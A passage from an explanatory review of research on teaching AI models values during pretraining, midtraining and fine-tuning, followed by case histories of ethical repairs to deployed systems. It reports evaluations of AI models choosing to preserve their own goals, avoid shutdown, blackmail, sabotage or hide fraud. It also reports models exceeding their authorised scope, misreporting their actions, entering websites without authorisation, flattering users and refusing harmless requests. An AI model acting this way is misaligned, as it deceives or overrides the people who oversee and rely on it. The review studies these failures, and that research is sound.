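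The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The bad action usually brings an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions but not the other 1,503, which drew on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

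| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and explains why it rejects it, and filtered training text would rarely include such descriptions. The gain on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised answers, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

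Part of the difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one. Training on the documents about good behaviour lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

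To test timing, Tice and colleagues added the good examples either throughout training or only in the last 1 per cent of it, before post-training. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time and the late one 15.2 per cent, although the late one had seen only about a tenth as many of the documents. The late version started from a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining and midtraining, so a developer could do the same with an existing base model. Its result supports one reader's guess, in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, that the content of the documents mattered more than when they appeared in training. But the team could not afford to repeat the pretraining, so nobody knows how much of the two-point gap could be due to chance.

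### A persona from the start of pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach a model the point of view of the assistant it would become. They began with a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant should have. Another language model read the opening part of a web document and wrote a short first-person comment on it, citing articles of the constitution where they applied. The researchers inserted the comment where that part ended, after a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies in conversation. For example, a comment on honesty might appear partway through a page promoting a fraud.

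The researchers added comments to every document that a classifier rated as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, which together made up about 10 per cent of all documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a per cent to the training text.

One model had the comments in its training data throughout pretraining, and another had them only in the final stage. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, which made the comparison unusually well matched. Both then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations with answers written in the voice of the constitution's assistant. The researchers ran the comparison at two sizes: 1.7 billion parameters with 100 billion tokens, and 3 billion parameters with 500 billion tokens.

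| Test | Advantage of early start, smaller model | Advantage of early start, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas involving AI risk | About 4 points | About 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | About 7 points | About 14 points |
| Resisting attacks | None | None |

Each dilemma offers two choices in a situation that neither the comments nor the conversations targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. At the larger size, the model trained on the comments late did no better on these dilemmas than one never trained on them. Starting early also changed which values ranked highest in the model's choices across the dilemmas. Truthfulness and justice came first, whereas learning and creativity came first for the models trained on the comments late or not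 at all.

Late comments made models resist attacks at least as well as early ones did. When the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry teaching, scores on the value tests fell in all of them, but the models with an early start still scored higher than the others. Compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and an early start gave no clear protection against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and refusals in every model.

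The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same persona as the comments, and not when the model trained on ordinary answers to the same prompts. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with the early start still cited those articles 21 per cent as often as it otherwise would, while a model without the early start never did. Something learned in pretraining had therefore carried over into the assistant's answers.

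Minder and colleagues conclude that robust alignment has to begin at the start of training. Their matched comparison is the best direct evidence for that view. But it covers only two model sizes, and the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so it's too early to say that the advantage will keep growing.

### When later examples conflict with the taught motive

Larger models do not necessarily retain what developers teach them late. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter, which assigns each voyage to a qualified crew, gives priority to those with the fewest voyages that year, and does not mention cost. Others read about dispatchers who choose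 the cheapest crew.

The largest model trained on 190 million tokens of text about one motive or the other, then on ordinary instruction-following, and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives led to different choices, it followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time if the text had been about the Charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time if the text had been about profit.

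The researchers then repeated the last stage with 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 per cent, changed to favour the opposite motive. Adherence to the Charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and adherence to the profit motive from 92 to 46. The model still explained and endorsed the Charter when asked about it in conversation, so an auditor who only interviewed the model would have missed the change.

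This fragility helps anyone repairing a model. A few conflicting examples can displace a good motive, but they can also weaken a bad one, as they did with the profit motive. However, the next person to fine-tune the model can displace the new motive just as easily, perhaps without intending to.

The documents also did little to teach rules that the later sample decisions never demonstrated. In another experiment, the sample decisions demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. After reading about all seven, the largest model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had read unrelated documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. This is a serious weakness because developers hope that documents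 will cover situations they cannot demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers, also weakened the effect. In one model, reading about the Charter raised adherence by 34 points after training on sample decisions, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. These figures are for models that answered without first reasoning in writing. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the Charter and then still chose the cheaper crew.

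Later training on unrelated examples can erase a value taught through documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. The comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens as the questions and answers.

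### Why the results differ

Baines and colleagues tested only late documents, so their results don't contradict either view about timing. They do show how weak a late lesson can be when later training contradicts it. In the other two main studies, post-training did not contradict the earlier lesson. A direct test of timing would be to teach a model the Charter from the start of pretraining and then train it on the same 164 conflicting examples. The closest existing evidence is discouraging, because Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good behaviour did not protect a model against a known problem in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

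*Alignment Pretraining* found that late material worked nearly as well as early material, while Minder and colleagues found that late material hardly affected values. Scale cannot easily explain this conflict. If the advantage of early material grew with scale, it should have been largest in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, where it was only two points.

Post-training is a more likely explanation for the different results. In Minder and colleagues' study, the early advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when the post-training did not match the persona. Tice and colleagues used general-purpose post-training whose safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by users, not with power-seeking or deception by the AI. An early start may have given their models tendencies that this training did not bring out. Differences between the tests may also have mattered. Many of Tice and colleagues' questions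 closely resembled the documents they had added, and a small amount of late training may be enough for familiar scenarios. The dilemmas in the other study were less similar to the training material. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

All three studies found that the effect of the documents depended heavily on the training that followed, so a developer can't settle a model's values in pretraining and then ignore them. The studies also share a weakness in how they measure values. The two comparisons of early and late teaching scored small models on multiple-choice questions. Minder and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities the model gave each option, because models this small often hedge when they write freely. The dispatcher had to make decisions, but in a simple invented world. A model that picks "report the fraud" from a list might still not report it during a long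 task.

### Results from the leading laboratories

Three large AI companies have tested value documents on bigger models and in more realistic situations. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that used Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about AI behaving well, another on the same amount about AI behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

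On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the documents about bad behaviour mostly helped as much as those about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make misbehaviour a more prominent concept for the model and so help it learn good behaviour faster later. The experiment did not test adding documents from the start of pretraining, which OpenAI thinks might have longer-lasting effects.

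Anthropic had more success with documents introduced late in training. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and on stories about AI behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two companies' results, and it fits Minder and colleagues' finding that later training has to support the values taught earlier.

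Conversations worked even better than documents in some of Anthropic's tests. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4, which had already finished its normal training, misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
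| 85 million tokens of the improved dilemmas | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations were quite unlike the tests because the person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the explanations accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent with it.

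Anthropic's results are strong evidence that developers can teach values late. They do not show that late teaching is best, because Anthropic did not compare it with an early start. The tests also cover only some kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and had a misconduct rate near zero on it, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models. Anthropic has used the newer methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but says that they would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

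*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports that example conversations were easier to use than documents for teaching positive traits to Gemini 3 Flash. The team tested the model under pressure, for instance as a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm delusions. Training on conversations improved results on all four safety tests. Training on documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from conversations, but it took the team many weeks to get working. Early attempts badly damaged the model's abilities, and starting from a model that had not yet gone through post-training seemed to help. That makes documents an awkward way to repair a finished assistant, even if they work well before post-training.

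The early models in Google DeepMind's project could list the desired values before they reliably acted on them, much like the dispatcher that endorsed the Charter. Example conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification taught one model to ask for it all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

Reinforcement learning can also teach values rather than weaken them. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted when people or programs tried to undermine them.

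### Steering during or after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to flatter users or make things up. A developer can try to prevent this during fine-tuning or correct it afterwards. Researchers can compare the two approaches using the same tool, persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. To find the vector for a trait, researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

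*v* = average with the trait − average with its opposite.

Subtracting a multiple of *v* from the activations while the finished model writes weakens the trait. To prevent the model from acquiring the trait in the first place, researchers add *v* during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because *v* already supplies the trait during training, the model's weights need to change less to produce it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that adding the vector could reverse the part of the training signal that would otherwise strengthen the trait, though this explained only some of the protection.

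Chen and Arditi compared the two approaches in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 facts about events after its original training, which also made it more likely to invent answers. Without steering, fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent. They then tested steering during fine-tuning and steering afterwards, each at a strength that returned invention to its original level. Accuracy was 79 per cent with steering during fine-tuning and 37 per cent with steering afterwards. Steering afterwards also lowered scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, while steering during fine-tuning preserved them.

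Prevention clearly worked better in this experiment, but both methods started with a finished model, so the result is not evidence about pretraining. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also repair an existing fault. Grant and colleagues first gave a model an "evil" persona, which scored 34 on a 100-point scale. They then trained it on more of the same malicious replies with the vector added, and the score fell to about 2. A developer can therefore use this method after a trait has appeared, though it requires another round of training. Strong steering can also keep a model from learning harmless behaviour. At the setting used for most comparisons, a model trained to write in capital letters did so only 51 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent.

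An independent audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found further side effects. They fine-tuned three models on flattering or invented answers while adding the matching vector. General-knowledge scores changed little, but the traits still appeared in 28 to 95 per cent of replies at the strongest setting, compared with 89 to 100 per cent without steering. The protection may have been weaker because they steered only one layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

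Steering the models against making things up also made them comply with far fewer harmful requests. In one model, the attack success rate fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects, and in another model it raised the rate from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. A developer who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would miss these changes. The audit does not show whether prevention works better than later correction, because Tang and colleagues applied the later correction to the original models, which had never acquired the traits.

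The damage that steering does to a finished model's abilities also varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 16 points when used to increase honesty, because it also altered harmless replies that needed no correction. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when used to increase compassion.

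## Repairs after deployment that failed

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company repairing a product already in use has customers and critics to consider, and it seldom publishes a test of the repair. The evidence on the cases below therefore comes mostly from journalists, leaked documents and the companies' own explanations. Two of the cases are not strictly repairs after launch, because Amazon's recruiting tool never got beyond a trial and Google corrected its image generator before releasing it.

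### Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released its Photos app, which sorts pictures by what they show. A couple of months later the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google apologised and blamed a shortage of Black people in its training photographs. The company stopped the app from using the label "gorilla" and promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

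When WIRED tested the app in 2018, Google confirmed that the app still blocked "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". WIRED's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also reports that a search for "African american" found only a picture of a grazing antelope, and that "black man" brought up black-and-white photographs. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas. That result may be out of date, because Google has since added a Gemini-based search that users can switch off, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

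The block quickly stopped the insult, but it changed only the words the app could use. People searching for gorillas therefore can't tell whether the underlying model has improved.

Google may also have had a good reason to keep the block after improving the model. If a retrained model made this mistake only once in ten million photographs of people, it would still make it 100 times in a billion, and a single mistake had caused the original scandal. Hardly anyone is harmed if the app can't find a gorilla. The block is therefore defensible as a permanent safeguard, but it failed as the stopgap Google presented in 2015, because outsiders were still running into it eight years later.

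### Amazon's recruiting model

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that gave job applicants one to five stars from their CVs. The programs favoured men, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. By 2015 Amazon had noticed the problem in the ratings for software jobs and other technical posts. The programs had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's team, and candidates from certain women's colleges.

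Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. Dastin reported that the programs might still discriminate in other ways, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

The edit was weak because it covered so little of the models' vocabulary. The team had built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and each had learned to recognise some 50,000 terms, according to NYSSCPA's *Amazon Discards Computer Program for Vetting Resumes* (2018). The models gave little weight to common IT skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Someone listing words that reveal an applicant's sex would probably omit "captured". Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in word embeddings, where the bias survived among words that looked neutral.

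The deeper fault was that the tool's goal was to find CVs resembling those in its training data, and removing words does not change that goal. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argued that such a tool is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

Amazon may have ended its recruiting tool project for a reason other than bias. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the technology was returning results almost at random, which would have been reason enough to stop. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone.

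This case is poor evidence that ethics cannot be added late, though writers often cite it as proof. The team found the bias about a year into development, when it controlled the data, the training and the choice of target, and no customers depended on the old rankings. It had nearly every advantage that early design is supposed to give but still chose a shallow repair, at least at first.

### Police face matching in the UK

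British police can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores how alike two faces are and suggests a match only if the score reaches a threshold. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

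The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for facial recognition, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The public learned of this only in December 2025, from Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

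The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 searches of this general kind in England and Wales in 2024. If the same percentages applied to all of them, the higher threshold would have left about 106,000 more searches a year without a possible match.

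Some of that drop was probably an improvement, though an officer would see it as a large loss. If the suspect's photograph is not in the database, every match the software suggests is wrong, and a good system should return nothing. Wilding and Boffey's figures don't separate the correct matches that police lost from the false ones they avoided. Without that breakdown, nobody can say how many fewer crimes police would have solved with the fairer setting.

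The laboratory's later tests help explain why the forces preferred the lower threshold. At the setting police used, the software found the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches when that person's photograph was among those searched, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But at some settings it produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would not say which threshold the police were using after the reversal.

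This repair worked technically, as expected from the experiments on output corrections. It failed because it lost leads for the people who decided whether to keep it, while the members of the public it protected from false matches would never know they had benefited. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match.

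Separate thresholds for each group, as in the classifier experiments, might have kept more leads, but the software or an officer would have had to classify every suspect by race, sex and age before searching.

More testing might not have helped, either. Home Office tests in 2022, a year after the search algorithm was updated, had already found more false matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The department has since bought a new algorithm, which it planned to start using in 2026. It says independent tests found no statistically significant bias in the new algorithm. The data protection regulator was also looking into the old algorithm by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

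### Gemini's image generator

Image generators trained on pictures from the web tend to draw doctors as white men and to repeat other stereotypes. Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, having tuned it to show a range of people. Within weeks, users were posting pictures Gemini had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

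Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of the product, explained the next day on Google's blog that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless requests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said a few days later that the feature should return within weeks. Google restored it six months later, in late August, first for paying customers, with a newer image model and tighter limits on what users could ask for.

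The tuning applied a reasonable value badly. A request for a picture of a person walking a dog leaves the person's appearance open, so varying it across pictures makes the results fairer. A request for a German soldier in 1943 largely settles what the person should look like, and applying the same rule there produces a false picture. The system therefore has to work out which kind of request it has received. A tester who tried only everyday requests would have missed the problem, because the correction works on all of them.

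The correction was already in place at launch, so this case is evidence against hasty or untested value work at any stage, not against late work in particular. After launch, Google repaired the problem by withdrawing the feature and bringing it back on a different model. That repair took much longer than Google expected, but it did not fail.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently changed the standing instructions that Grok receives before each reply, adding a line that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted posts and removed that line. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that an update, active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions that made Grok copy the tone and views of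 the posts it was answering. The company said that it had removed the old code and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

Days later, xAI had to patch the new Grok 4 as well. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the earlier episode and answered "Hitler". Changing the instructions had not stopped Grok from taking its character from whatever it found online. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six leading models at countering antisemitic and extremist material. That test covered much more than the July fault, so it shows that Grok was still weak in this area, but not that the July repair had stopped working.

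A different fault appeared around the new year. People used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in very little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The changes came in steps:

| Date | Change | What people found next |
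|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying subscribers could ask Grok for images in replies on X | Anyone could still make them with the separate Grok app |
| 14 January 2026 | X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users | Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from the chatbot in 45 of 55 attempts |
| Late January 2026 | No further announced change | The reporters succeeded in 29 of 43 attempts |

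The reporters had uploaded pictures of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people in them did not consent. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent might reflect an unannounced improvement or just different requests. Either way, the restrictions had mainly reduced what Grok posted publicly on X, where the scandal was, and had much less effect on what it would make in private.

The changes did not settle the matter for regulators. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January, after both of the changes in the table. The Commission's questions included whether X had properly assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. Opening an investigation does not establish that X failed to do so, but a later patch cannot replace a risk assessment that was due before launch.

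Outsiders cannot easily tell to what extent xAI was unable to fix Grok and to what extent it was unwilling. Musk had promoted the chatbot as less restricted than its rivals, and its image tool had offered a "spicy" mode since the previous summer. Each new restriction would therefore remove part of what xAI was selling.

### An update withdrawn and a model held back

OpenAI has removed this kind of fault both before and after release. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

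In an account of the episode published that May, OpenAI traced the fault to several training changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

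In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes them as tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope and whether it correctly reports what it has done. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published in Japan Today.

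| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Flattery and uncritical agreement | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its actions |
| Warning before release | Some testers' impressions | Worse results in two evaluations |
| Public exposure | About four days | None through a product launch |
| Remedy | Restore the previous version | Keep the base model and work on the failings |

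The two remedies are more alike than their dates suggest. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI intended to keep using Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. In terms of training, that is a late repair, but the test came early, which spared the public. OpenAI had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor by 17 November, so holding Astra back delayed the next version by only weeks.

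Stopping the launch still had disadvantages for OpenAI, because it came the day before the company's annual conference for developers and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson praises the decision but objects that a private company with such strong reasons to release should not be the one to decide. The police case supports the objection, since there too the organisation that bore the burden of a safety measure could cancel it.

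Holding a model back does not prevent harm inside the company or from models already released. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Jackson also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

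Restoring an earlier version of a system removes a fault only if that version doesn't have it. OpenAI could easily repair GPT-4o this way because the fault came with one update and the company still had the previous version. As far as anyone knows, Google could not do the same in 2015 because it had no earlier Photos model without the fault.

### Sorting the causes

Four causes recur in these cases: the repair treated a symptom and left its source in place, it hurt the operator's own goal, it ignored context, or nobody tested the result well enough. Most cases involve more than one. The last column of the table covers whether a deeper repair was no longer possible because of the delay, which could not be determined from the experiments.

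| Case | Main cause of failure | Another likely cause | Was a deeper repair still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Symptom patched | Removing the block risked another scandal | Yes, Google promised one |
| Amazon | Symptom patched | The models were poor at the job anyway | Yes, the tool was still on trial |
| Police matching | Operator's goal | The public didn't know | Yes, the Home Office bought a new algorithm |
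| Gemini images | Context ignored | Too few historical requests in testing | Yes, it took six months |
| Grok | Symptom patched | Permissiveness was a selling point | Probably, since xAI controls the model |

The timing of the repair did not clearly rule out a deeper one in any of these cases. The owners could still retrain or replace the model, and two of them later replaced it. This fits the idea that late repairs often fail because they are shallow, and that owners choose shallow repairs because they are quick and end the bad publicity. Late repairs do come under that pressure, so advocates of early design can still attribute part of the failure to lateness, but they can't claim that the systems had become too fixed to change.

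Starting earlier would not have removed the cause of failure in the police case either. If the designers had chosen the strict threshold in 2014, police forces would have had the same reason to lobby for a looser one. When a value conflicts with the operator's interests, something has to stop the operator from weakening it, whether designers built it in or someone added it later. That safeguard could be a legal duty, a contract, or a regulator who has to approve any change to it.

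Poor testing is harder to establish than the other causes. Reuters showed that Grok's restrictions didn't always work, but xAI may have known that and gone ahead anyway. The Home Office had test results and left the system in use. GPT-4o is the only clear case of a missing test, because OpenAI admitted it. In the other cases, the people responsible may have tested the repair and not acted on the results.

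Classifying these cases by cause involves judgement. Another reader could call Google's block a success or attribute Grok's failure to the operator's goal. Five cases are also too few to show which cause is most common.

### Which repairs become case histories

These cases are also a biased sample, because a failed repair causes a second scandal and is more likely to be reported than one that works. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies make 1,000 ethical repairs and 900 of them succeed. If journalists write about 20 per cent of the failures and 1 per cent of the successes, the public record will contain 20 failures and 9 successes. Someone relying on that record would conclude that about 70 per cent of repairs fail, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A much smaller difference in coverage would still distort the record. The AI Incident Database doesn't correct this bias, since it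 collects reports of things that went wrong.

Failed repairs can also go unreported. Amazon's became public about three years after the company noticed the fault, because people who knew about the project talked to Reuters. The police reversal stayed out of the news for more than a year. Other failures have presumably never become public, especially where the people harmed couldn't tell that a system had treated them unfairly. Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger.

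A better sample would be drawn from repairs rather than scandals. Researchers could take every fairness or safety change that a group of companies recorded over several years, then test each one a year later. Menzies and colleagues were able to do something similar for ordinary software faults because developers had logged every fix as they made it. No comparable set of records exists for ethical repairs, and companies have little reason to share their own.

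Even a perfect sample wouldn't show how the same systems would have turned out if their makers had addressed the problem before launch, and that comparison matters most to the argument about timing. Nobody knows what Google Photos would have done if its makers had collected more photographs of Black people before May 2015. It might never have made the mistake, or it might have made it a month later about somebody else. Gemini's designers thought about representation before launch and still ended up with a scandal about it, which is some reason for caution about assuming that earlier work would have prevented the mistake.

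## Repairs after deployment that worked

Organisations have more reason to publish the results of an ethical repair when those results look good. Three systems with published figures on their repair are an algorithm that picks patients for extra care, a formula that affects how soon Americans with failing kidneys get a transplant, and Twitter's automatic photo cropping. All three were in wide use before anyone repaired them.

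### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

Many US hospitals use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help. One such product is Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that when Impact Pro gave Black and white patients the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

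The algorithm went wrong because it predicted what a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was, and the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two people have the same five chronic conditions. One sees doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. If the model predicts both costs perfectly and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first person will get in. The second would have to become much sicker to qualify. If Black patients are more often in the second person's position, the programme will pass over more of them, even if the model doesn't use race as an input.

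An accuracy test would have missed this, because the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. Output corrections would have missed it too.

Optum repeated the analysis and got the same result, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). The researchers then worked with the company, unpaid, on a new version of the algorithm that predicted a combination of health and cost. They measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same risk score, according to a summary by the US health policy foundation NIHCM. The new version cut this excess by 84 per cent.

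This was a deep repair to a finished product, and Optum already had the diagnoses it needed, because the bias measure uses them. But the measure is also similar to the new training target, so a model trained partly on patients' health should do well on a test that counts their illnesses, whether or not the programme helps the right people.

There seems to be no public confirmation that hospitals ever received the corrected version. Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading". The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, reported at the time that New York State officials had asked UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but this is not a count of patients who got help. The 84 per cent reduction in bias is therefore good evidence that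 a developer can correct a badly chosen target after deployment, but it does not show whether this developer did so in practice.

Later research supports the diagnosis. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used health insurance claims to test a tool for comparing possible targets. The tool could pick out the least biased of three targets (chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) from the records of only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

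### The kidney function formula

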